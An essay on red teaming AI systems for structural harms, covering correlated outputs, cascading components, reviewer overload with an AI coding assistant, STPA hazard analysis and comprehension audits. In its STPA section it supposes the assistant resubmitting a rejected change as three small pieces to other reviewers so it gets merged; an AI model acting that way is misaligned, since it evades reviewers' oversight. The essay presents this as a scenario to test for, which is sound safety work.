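# Red teaming for structural harms that come from benign AI outputs

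## Why tests for bad outputs miss structural harm

Red teaming is an organised attempt, by people assigned to challenge a system, to find out how it could fail or cause harm. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it from there through American Cold War simulations to computer security, where the US National Security Agency began in the 1980s to have independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Few people in AI knew of red teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. In AI, the term now usually means writing prompts to elicit harmful outputs from a language model and counting how often they succeed.

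An output-level test scores outputs or single conversations one at a time and counts how many are bad. Such tests catch a lot. If a chatbot explains how to make nerve gas, anyone who reads the transcript can see the problem. But many outputs are benign, meaning that a competent reviewer who sees only the prompt and the output would accept the output. An output-level test doesn't count these as bad, even if they lead to harm later.

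Structural harm comes from the pattern of many outputs and the responses to them, so it can occur even when no single output is at fault. Red teamers can recognise it by looking for a broken guarantee. A guarantee is something a product's maker promises or its users rely on, stated specifically enough that someone could check whether it is true. "A person reviews every change" is a guarantee, but "We take safety seriously" is not, because no observation would count against it.

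### A thousand correct answers

Suppose the maker of a navigation app promises drivers the fastest route. Two roads lead into town. Road A takes 10 + n/50 minutes with n cars on it, and road B always takes 25 minutes. One morning, a thousand drivers ask for directions at nearly the same time, while A is still empty. The app compares 10 minutes with 25 for each driver and recommends A. They all follow the advice, so the trip takes 10 + 1000/50 = 30 minutes instead of the 10 the app estimated. Any one of them would have arrived five minutes sooner by taking B.

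A reviewer who checks the thousand answers will find no mistake, because each was right given the reading available at the time. Yet the promise failed for every driver. It would have held if the app had sent 750 cars down A and 250 down B, since both roads would then have taken 25 minutes.

The failure begins only when enough drivers take road A, so a small test won't show it. The road takes 12 minutes with 100 cars and 20 with 500, and the advice to take it is good in both cases. A pilot with 500 drivers would rightly pass. The advice starts to fail at the 751st car, even though the software and its answers haven't changed.

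### The gap, stated formally

Write x for a prompt, y for the output, and h(x, y) for a score that equals 1 if a reviewer flags the pair as harmful and 0 if not. An output-level test runs the system on N prompts and reports the average

(1/N) · [h(x₁, y₁) + h(x₂, y₂) + … + h(x_N, y_N)],

which estimates how often the system produces something a reviewer would flag. The truth of a guarantee depends on much more, namely the whole history

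H = (x₁, y₁, s₁; x₂, y₂, s₂; …; x_T, y_T, s_T),

where each s stands for the state of the people and surroundings at that step: who is already on the road, what other users have just heard, whether anyone still checks the answers. Let G(H) be true if the guarantee held over that history.

On the bad morning, every h is zero and the guarantee G is false. Even a sharper reviewer with a better h cannot close this gap, because the pairs of prompt and output don't contain the information needed to tell whether G holds. If the same thousand questions and answers were spread over many quiet nights, each driver would find road A empty and arrive in about 10 minutes. The pairs would be identical to those of the bad morning, so every score computed from them one pair at a time would be identical too, but G would be true.

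Testing more prompts does not help either. By a standard rule of thumb, if N independent trials produce no bad output, the true rate of bad outputs is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean prompts therefore put the rate below about 0.03%, and a million put it below 0.0003%. These bounds cover only how often the app gives a bad answer, and it gave none on the morning in question.

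A tester could give the reviewer more information, such as the number of drivers who received the same advice in the last minute. That would work, but the test would no longer be output-level, because the score would now depend on the state s. Much of the work of testing for structural harm is finding a practical way to include s in the score.

### Composition, correlation and adaptation

Benign outputs lead to structural harm in three ways. The Road A example illustrates one of them, correlation. Many people receive the same or similar outputs, so errors and exclusions occur together. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects loses one job, but if fifty employers use the same screening model, the applicant can lose all fifty.

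In adaptation, using the system changes people or institutions, and they lose something the guarantee depended on. A programmer who has approved four hundred good AI-written changes in a row may approve the next one without really reading it. Every change still has a person's approval, but the promise that a person reviews every change is no longer true.

In composition, harmless steps or answers add up to a harmful result, and this can happen within a single product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages, which are about project deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service checks whether this material indicates a mental-health crisis and classifies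 it as one. The system then retrieves a crisis-intervention plan and sends it, with the context, to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The result is that a moment of stress becomes a high-priority workplace case with a formal report on file.

The service based its crisis verdict on a remark about feeling overwhelmed, together with evidence of deadlines and late nights. On that evidence, a cautious reviewer might well have agreed with the verdict. A test of that one service might have caught what looks like an ordinary false alarm, but its vendor may never have tried this combination. Even though the final reply was appropriate to a crisis, an employee who had relied on the chatbot as a place to let off steam would have lost that outlet.

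Neumann and Singh call the cumulative interaction of components a cascade and give practical reasons why auditors miss it. The model provider, the application developer and the user each see and control only their own part of the chain. The chain also changes as it runs, since a positive result from the crisis check activates components that would otherwise stay idle. The effects of components can also blend, so nobody can tell afterwards which one was responsible. According to Neumann and Singh, auditors mostly examine either the underlying model alone or the finished application as a black box. Someone testing the black box might notice that a report had appeared but would struggle to explain it. Neumann and Singh want audits of the cascade to complement tests of the model, not replace them. Their paper makes the argument and suggests research directions, but it doesn't include a completed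 audit of a deployed chain.

### Structural harm and structural risk

The word "structural" had a wider meaning when it entered discussions of AI risk. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts sorted every risk into misuse or accident, and so looked only at the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved in the last step before the harm. Their counterexample was the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Historians still dispute how much this mattered, but if the reading is right, trains that ran as intended helped start and widen a war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set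 off the slide.

Later writers disagree about whether this marks out a class of risks. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a co-written forum post, Whittlestone treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does treat structural risks as a class, defining them as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment instead, partly because each structural risk often needs its own approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, systemic risk, for risks from widespread deployment, and statutes define that term more narrowly.

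The jam on road A would not count as structural under Google DeepMind's definition, because the app's maker could prevent it alone by splitting the traffic. Much structural harm from products is similarly tractable. The fault lies in a pattern, but one company produces the pattern and can change it. The word "structural" tends to excuse those responsible. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that the word suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, which drivers delayed by the jam could reasonably dispute.

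### What testers look at now

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind survey, collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023 and sorted them by how much context each took in. Evaluations at the capability layer examine what the model produces, those at the human-interaction layer examine what happens when people use it, and those at the systemic layer examine its effects on society. Most evaluations were at the capability layer, an imbalance that Rauh and colleagues named the context gap. Socioeconomic harms and harms to human autonomy were partial exceptions. The gap arose partly because AI practitioners knew and liked automated benchmarks, and because companies tended to publish their evaluations as part of a model's launch.

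Since then, researchers have done more work on the outer layers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, describes an emerging science of AI's effects on society that uses field tests, studies of human participants and analyses of usage. One team it cites studied posts on a ChatGPT discussion board and found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press first reported on it. The contributors still call the assessment of downstream impacts "greatly under-emphasized" and report that audits of whole systems and organisations are not common.

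Benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, still mostly score outputs item by item. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and fails. Only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues list herding, or correlated behaviour, among several AI agents as one effect that such open-ended work can uncover. A benchmark is a fixed list of items almost by definition, so a review of benchmarks was always likely to find item-by-item scoring, and these percentages don't indicate how many field studies exist.

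An evaluation can involve people and still test only the model's outputs. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of Google's assessment of whether its Gemini models posed a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons risk. Google asked domain experts to judge the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions, but nobody measured what a person could do, or might stop doing, with those answers.

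Developers' own reports lean towards the same kind of evidence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, on how fully they covered seven kinds of social impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention. One interviewee attributed this to companies' fear for their reputations, which makes toxicity a standard part of corporate risk management. The paper did not score effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how a model is deployed. The developers' low scores therefore cover only the impacts they can most easily assess before release.

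Red teamers' idea of harm is clearest in the datasets they use. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Contents | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 38,000 comparisons from human raters | Outputs that human preferences mark as harmful |
| AdvBench | 2023 | 500 adversarial strings | Violations of the model's alignment or safety constraints |
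| BeaverTails | 2023 | 30,207 question-and-answer pairs | Successful jailbreaks and unsafe generations |
| HarmBench | 2024 | About 2,400 test cases | Content that fits a standard list, such as violence, hate or self-harm |

Each of these definitions describes a property of a response, and no answer about road A would meet any of them. The definitions also spread when people reuse datasets. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use such datasets, and ten of them worked with existing data, which often meant inheriting its categories of harm. Nineteen studied single prompts and replies, and only three studied longer conversations. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace part of this to red teaming's origins in security, because defining a threat as a hostile actor or a trick question leaves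 out harms that have no attacker. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study is better evidence about public datasets than about what companies' internal teams do.

Recorded harm is spread more evenly across the layers than the tests are. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) used the same three layers as the 2024 survey to classify 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Excluding seven cases, it placed 1,107 incidents at the capability layer, 472 in human interaction and 315 at the systemic layer. About 42% of these incidents fell outside the capability layer, where Rauh and colleagues had found most of the evaluations.

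That figure does not measure how common structural harm is, because an incident at the human interaction layer can be plain misuse, and a systemic one can start from a single bad output. The language models that coded the incidents also agreed less closely on the layer than on the type of risk. Incident databases probably miss some structural harm too, because they depend on press coverage, and journalists report events. A review team that has gradually stopped reading what it approves is unlikely to make the news until something else goes wrong.

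### Whether this is still red teaming

A security engineer might accept all of this and still object to calling it red teaming. Studying what happens to drivers, employees or reviewers over months sounds like policy analysis, or the monitoring any operator does after release.

Majumdar and colleagues would answer that the narrow usage is the newer one. They describe red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking. Their history of it includes a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue against whatever view prevailed. It tested assumptions rather than machines. For AI, they distinguish micro-level red teaming, which probes the model, from macro-level red teaming, which covers the whole system from the first idea to its retirement. A macro-level team first asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design it asks how users might come to rely on the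 system too much, and during maintenance it asks whether staff have had so many false alarms that they would ignore a real one. They also want red teams to look for second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour, and to watch for drift over time. They think current practice focuses far too much on the micro level.

The history of the term "red teaming" only partly justifies using it here, and what the team does is a better justification. A policy analyst might ask whether navigation apps are good for towns. A red team tests one promise about one app by trying to construct a morning scenario in which it fails. The team then reports either a measured failure, such as 751 cars, or that it found none.

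An operator who monitors live use learns of a failure only once drivers are stuck in traffic, whereas a red team can simulate the jam before release. The red team can also test whether the monitoring would detect such a failure. If the app's maker had tracked the share of answers that were correct when given, the figure would have stayed at 100% throughout the jam.

The objection is partly right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might help states locate each other's nuclear missiles and so make deterrence less stable. That worry doesn't involve a product or a promise that could be broken, so studying it is policy analysis. The macro-level programme also has a weakness. Majumdar and colleagues supply good questions for every stage of a system's life, but they set no thresholds, report no trial on a real product, and concede that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. A team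 that asks whether users might over-rely on a system and answers "possibly" has not run a test, because it needs to say beforehand which promise over-reliance would break and how much over-reliance would break it. Safety engineers can work this out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which does not require any component to have failed.

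## Stating the guarantee and tracing how it can fail

Suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant to software firms. The assistant writes changes to a firm's code, and the firm's engineers review each change before merging it into the live product. To reassure buyers, the company promises that "a person understands and approves every change", because "people stay in charge" would be too vague to test. Even with this wording, a tester and a salesperson could look at the same week of work and disagree about whether the company kept its promise.

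### From a promise to a claim that can fail

To prevent that argument, the company has to fix five things before anyone runs a test.

| Element | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Population | Every change written by the assistant that reaches the live product, however small |
| Period | Each working day of the first six months of use |
| Measure | Whether the person who approved the change can explain, without AI help, what it does, why the product needs it and how it could go wrong |
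| Threshold | All of them, so one unexplained change breaks the guarantee |
| Comparison | The same test on changes that engineers wrote in the three months before |

If the population left out "minor" changes, the assistant could get a large change through as a series of minor ones. A six-month average would hide what happens in the week before a launch, when reviewers are busiest. The threshold is strict because the guarantee says "every". A company that finds this too strict can promise 95% instead, as long as it tells its customers. A comparison with the period before the assistant arrived helps show whether the assistant was responsible, though it doesn't determine whether the guarantee held. If engineers could explain only 70% of their colleagues' changes during that period, the firm already had a problem.

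AI red teams rarely work from specifications like this. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against a product's own safety specification should come before testing against abstract principles, because the right behaviour depends on the product. A tool for novelists may need to produce violent material that a maths tutor for children never should. They want researchers to know what would count as a breach and how to measure it. They also distinguish the model (the trained network), the product (the application built on it) and the system (the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings). The coding guarantee is a claim about the system, because the reviewers are outside both the model and the product. Wang and colleagues write mainly about attackers, but their argument for specifications applies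 equally when there is no attacker.

Vague wording lets people choose its meaning after they have seen the results. If "oversees" can mean "clicked approve", the company will pass the test. Analysts who start from vague wording also struggle with the later steps and miss important cases, which is why Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, warn against hazards such as "aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which don't specify what condition to prevent. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, similarly criticize AI developers who promise that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but give neither a definition nor a number.

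### Who chooses the losses

Before any engineering starts, someone has to decide whom the guarantee protects and from what. In STPA, a loss is an outcome that stakeholders refuse to accept. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each one values, and turning each value into a loss. For the coding assistant, an engineering manager would probably list outages and leaked data. A reviewer might add being blamed for a change they had no time to read. That loss is easy to miss if no reviewer is consulted, and it gives the red team a different failure to look for.

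Khlaaf and Myers West argue for a division of labour that they trace to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists estimate how large a risk is, while the public's representatives decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of doing both jobs. No parliament will set the threshold for a coding tool, but the same principle applies on a small scale. The manager whose bonus depends on the release date shouldn't decide alone how many unexplained changes are acceptable.

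Members of the public usually join red teaming too late to have any say in this. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that the events let the public evaluate existing systems, but not shape systems still in development. One AI governance expert told them that people don't care about the details of design and "just want to be protected". That may be true, but choosing what to protect people from is more than a design detail.

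The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise gave participants 21 categories of harm. Such lists help testers cover known problems, but one practitioner told Singh and colleagues in an interview that people tend to rely on the list and reproduce examples of what it already covers. It therefore makes sense to ask stakeholders an open question first and settle the list of losses later, before testing begins. The company should also decide in advance who has to act on a failure. Organisations rarely told the outside red teamers in the study what they had done about the problems found.

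### Accidents without a broken part

After listing the losses, an analyst has to work out how they could happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system. Safety depends on how the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by checking them one at a time. In STAMP, an accident happens when the system's controls fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits. Analysts naturally look for parts that might break, but a broken part is only one possible reason for that failure.

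NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, shows how this can happen. Leveson and Thomas explain that the lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this but left it out of the software requirements. To even out the load on the processor, the programmers had the software start running before it was needed. It registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft was lost even though the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

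Older methods of hazard analysis start from failures or deviations:

- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the components, asks how each could fail and follows the effects.
- In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the analyst considers deviations from the intended design, such as too much flow in a pipe, or none.

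A fault tree for the coding assistant might have "a faulty change reaches users" at the top. Below it would be three conditions that must all hold: the assistant writes a fault, the automated tests miss it, and the reviewer misses it. If every change is correct, the first condition never holds, so the tree shows no accident even if the reviewers stopped reading weeks ago. A HAZOP would do better, but only if somebody had specified how long a review should take, because "less review time than intended" would then count as a deviation.

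The arithmetic in a fault tree can mislead too. Suppose the tests miss 10% of faults and reviewers also miss 10%. If the two are independent, 1% of faults get past both. But a reviewer who sees that the tests passed may read less carefully. If reviewers miss half the faults the tests missed, 5% get through, five times the calculated figure.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios these older methods found, plus others that often involved software or no failure at all. They helped invent STPA and cite presentations at their own workshops as evidence, so a buyer should treat this as a strong claim from an interested party.

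### The coding assistant in four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst begins with three losses:

- L-1: Users lose data or service.
- L-2: The firm can no longer repair or alter its own product without the assistant.
- L-3: Reviewers take the blame for changes they had no chance to understand.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, each describing the whole system and linked to its losses. "The reviewer is distracted" wouldn't qualify, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. The coding assistant needs three:

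- H-1: The live product contains changes that no approver can explain (L-1, L-2, L-3).
- H-2: Changes arrive faster than reviewers can understand them (L-1, L-3).
- H-3: A known fault stays in the product although a fix is ready (L-1).

The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H-1 becomes "the approver of every change in the live product must be able to explain it". A second kind of constraint covers what to do if the hazard occurs anyway. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example for advanced AI in which the system must detect when a model's capabilities have outgrown its safeguards, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. The equivalent for H-2 is that the firm must notice when changes arrive faster than reviewers can handle them and hold back the excess.

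Next, the analyst draws a control diagram, which shows who controls whom and what information each controller gets back. Engineering managers are at the top. They set output targets, assign reviewers and can cap the number of changes entering review. They see how many changes the team merged and how many it later undid. Below them, reviewers approve or reject the assistant's changes. They see the code, the assistant's summary of it and the test results. The assistant, below the reviewers, submits changes and receives test results and reviewers' comments. The live product is at the bottom and sends error reports back up. The diagram shows no feedback to the managers about whether the reviewers understood what they approved.

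**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now asks when each action in the diagram would lead to a hazard. The answer depends on context. In a chemical reactor example from slides published by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a computer's command to close the water valve is hazardous while the catalyst valve is open. Similarly, clicking to approve is fine after a careful reading but unsafe without one.

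| Action | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Too long or too brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves a change | A security fix waits while users are exposed (H-3) | Reviewer approves a change they can't explain (H-1) | Reviewer approves before the assistant's last edits arrive (H-1) | A standing approval for small edits continues after the edits become large (H-1) |
| Manager caps incoming changes | No cap when changes exceed review time (H-2) | Cap keeps an urgent fix out of the queue (H-3) | Cap comes after days of backlog (H-2) | Manager lifts the cap before the backlog clears (H-2) |
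| Assistant submits a change | Assistant holds back a finished fix (H-3) | Assistant submits a correct change when reviewers have no time left (H-2) | Reviewer receives the second of two linked changes first (H-1) | Assistant keeps adding small edits to a file until nobody can follow the whole (H-1) |

None of the twelve entries requires the assistant to write a bug. The H-3 entries rule out the easy remedy of slowing everything down.

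Finally, the analyst writes **loss scenarios**, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. A manager may set no cap because the only figures available, merged and reverted changes, both look excellent. One reviewer may skim out of habit. Another may ask an AI tool what the change does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of survey respondents reported using AI to understand the changes they review or to guide the review. If the AI's explanation contains the same mistake as the code, the reviewer will learn the mistake and repeat it with confidence.

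Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to consider safe actions that have no effect. Suppose a reviewer rejects a large change, and the assistant resubmits it as three small ones to three other people. Each sees a reasonable edit and approves it, so the change ends up in the product despite the rejection. A red team can try this in a copy of the firm's system. The product fails the test if the three pieces are approved without anyone recognising that together they make up the rejected change.

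### When the reviewers run out of time

H-2 needs only arithmetic. Suppose the firm has 20 reviewers who each have 300 minutes a day for reviewing, or 6,000 minutes in total. Before the assistant arrived, engineers produced 200 changes a day, which left 30 minutes to review each one. With the assistant they produce 400, which leaves 15 minutes.

If a real review takes 20 minutes, the team can do at most 6,000 / 20 = 300 a day. At least 100 of the 400 changes must then go without one. In general, with R reviewers, M minutes each, N changes and t minutes for a real review, the number of changes that miss out is at least

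N − (R × M) / t,

whenever that is above zero. One hundred is the best case, in which reviewers give 300 changes their full 20 minutes and ignore the rest. If they divide their time equally, every change gets 15 minutes and none of the 400 gets a real review.

The assistant's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee would fail from the 301st change of the day onwards even if all 400 changes were correct. To keep the guarantee, the firm could cap changes at 300 a day or employ 27 reviewers. It could also dispute the figure of 20 minutes per review, because at 15 minutes the current reviewers could check all 400 changes. The red team therefore has to measure review time on real changes instead of accepting an estimate from either side. Monitoring review times after release is a separate job.

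Something close to this happened at a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

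| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

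Yet the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and follow-up bug fixes didn't become more common. A manager could reasonably conclude that the missing reviews would have added little. He et al. take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which does count in the assistant's favour. The company would have met a guarantee that "output doubles and reverts don't rise".

Reverts are a poor test of the coding guarantee, though. Somebody has to notice a problem and trace it to a particular change before undoing it, which may take longer than the study lasted. He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. A rising number of changes also dilutes the revert rate. They estimate that AI use multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and total changes by 1.8. A developer who went from 10 reverts in 100 changes to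 14 in 180 would see the revert rate fall from 10% to 7.8%. Most importantly, the guarantee concerns the people rather than the code, and nobody has a reason to revert a change that works, even if nobody understands it.

The study doesn't prove that reviewers stopped understanding the code either, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. If this company had promised that a person understands and approves every change, the data would clearly show that the approval part failed, but not whether the understanding part did. The approval part would have failed before the mandate too, when 11% of changes had no human review.

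### Testing whether anyone understands

Testing the other half requires questioning the reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing so in AI laboratories. An auditor picks a piece of work and studies it without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, with too little notice for them to cram. They must explain the design, the behaviour of the code and the decisions behind the work without an AI system to answer for them. If they have even one critical gap in their knowledge, they fail the audit, and nothing that depends on the work can be released until they remedy the failure.

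The number of audits depends on how common failure is. If a fraction f of the work would fail and the auditor draws n pieces at random, the chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In the worked example, at least 100 of 400 changes, or 25%, get no real review. If their approvers can't explain them, 17 audits have a 99% chance of exposing the problem. If the failure rate were 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits. If only one change in 400 failed, even a 90% chance of finding a failure would take about 920 audits. Sampling can therefore refute "every change" with few audits when the guarantee is badly broken, but it can't confirm that the guarantee holds.

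The firm would have to adapt the procedure. Bodkin and colleagues audit whole contributions, which may include hundreds of changes, and accept an explanation from any team member. The coding guarantee is about the individual approver, so the auditor would question that person, probably for ten minutes instead of ninety. The interview should take place within a day or two, because some approvers will have read a change carefully and forgotten it by the following week. Even then, the interview partly tests memory, so the comparison with older, human-written changes becomes important.

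### Adapting STPA to AI

STPA developed around aircraft and power plants, where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One system, in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. Another, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses without a person in the loop. The third case covered text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. They analysed three parts of each system's development or use, producing nine control diagrams in total.

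The four steps carried over, but the list of losses grew. Alongside death and injury, Rismani and colleagues included poor performance and what they call sociotechnical losses, such as a patient's loss of privacy or autonomy. The storyboard case had no safety-critical losses. Its list included loss of creativity and loss of diversity, which checking individual images for bad content would not reveal. Correlation and adaptation produce these kinds of losses, so the longer list makes STPA much more useful for structural harm. But a team would still have to choose a measure and a threshold for "loss of creativity" before it could fail a product on it.

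The diagrams also had to change, because an AI system's role depends on how people use it. The sepsis alarm gives advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases. Similarly, the coding assistant gains some control over reviewers when managers begin to count every rejected change against them.

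PHASE also adds loss scenarios in which the AI's capabilities change after the analysis. Retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can outpace the safeguards designed for the earlier version. If a new release of the coding assistant wrote changes twice as long, a 20-minute review could take 40 minutes, and the 6,000 minutes would cover only 150 changes a day. The firm would have to redo this calculation with each release, even if the new version made fewer mistakes.

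The three cases show that people can carry out the analysis on very different AI systems. They don't show that it prevents harm, or that it finds more than another method would. The lead author did the analyses, and co-authors and outside experts checked them.

### What it costs and what software can do

Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes far fewer resources than the older methods, but people who apply it to AI tend to emphasise how much work it takes. For the insulin case, Rismani's team met two researchers monthly for eight months. The storyboard case took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A firm analysing its own product would already know much of what the team had to ask, but it would still need someone who understands both the product and the method. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because newcomers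 get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. He saw a need for this seven years after co-writing the handbook, which suggests that the last step still relies heavily on skill.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect what they include, and that a careless team can leave out the social parts of the system. They suggest that several analysts, preferably from different backgrounds, work separately and compare their lists. For the coding assistant, one analyst should be a reviewer.

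Language models can do some of the work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built a free tool that completes parts of an analysis, and report high accuracy on real STPA models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, warn that without guardrails, such a tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a constraint as vague as "the system should be safe", and keep no record of how it reached its results.

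Tetteh and colleagues' own tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it blank, so it cannot skip any, but the quality of the contents still depends on the model. When the team had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight of the principles the team had written for governing such tools, and a weaker pair recovered three. Comparing models is also hard. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models because they had given the same controllers different names.

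The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 30 hours to check 183 of them. A safety team that approves the list without reading it repeats the problem with the coding assistant. Software is best used to make sure the table has no empty cells. People still have to choose the losses and thresholds and read the result.

### Borrowed words

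A company could do all of this badly and still publish an impressive document. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI firms have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. Their main example is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument must meet a threshold set beforehand. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set targets, when its purpose is to show that a system meets them. They also criticise AI developers' use of the term "red-teaming", because probing a model for harmful outputs without a specific use in mind can't show that it meets any safety requirement.

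Their paper is about military uses of AI, where the stakes are far higher than in code review, but the criticism also applies to STPA. The method produces constraints, but it doesn't specify how many violations are tolerable or prove that the firm enforces the constraints. A company can draw the control diagram and fill in all twelve cells without changing anything it does.

Khlaaf and Myers West would fill the gap with established thresholds, and they cite safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when needed. At level 2, it may fail in 0.1% to 1% of those cases. Leveson and Thomas would object that software and people don't fail at random, so a probability of failure means little for either. The objection is a strong one in the code-review example, because a reviewer who is reliable at 200 changes a day may be useless at 400.

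The two positions are easier to reconcile for a guarantee like this one than for a weapon. The firm can count how many approvers failed to explain the changes they approved last month, at that month's workload, instead of predicting how often reviewers fail in general. It can repeat the count when the workload or the assistant changes. An outsider can then check whether the threshold was set before the count and whether the firm held back a release when the threshold wasn't met.

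## Testing whether harmless steps combine into harm

The software firm can test its guarantee one change at a time, because the approver of a change either can or can't explain it. Promises to keep something secret are harder to test, because two answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal the secret together. Suppose an employer lets managers ask for statistics about staff health but promises that no manager will learn about any individual's health. A manager asks how many employees have diabetes, and the system answers 41. The manager then asks how many employees other than Maria have it, and the system answers 40. A reviewer who saw either answer alone would accept it, but the manager now knows Maria has diabetes.

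### A budget for privacy

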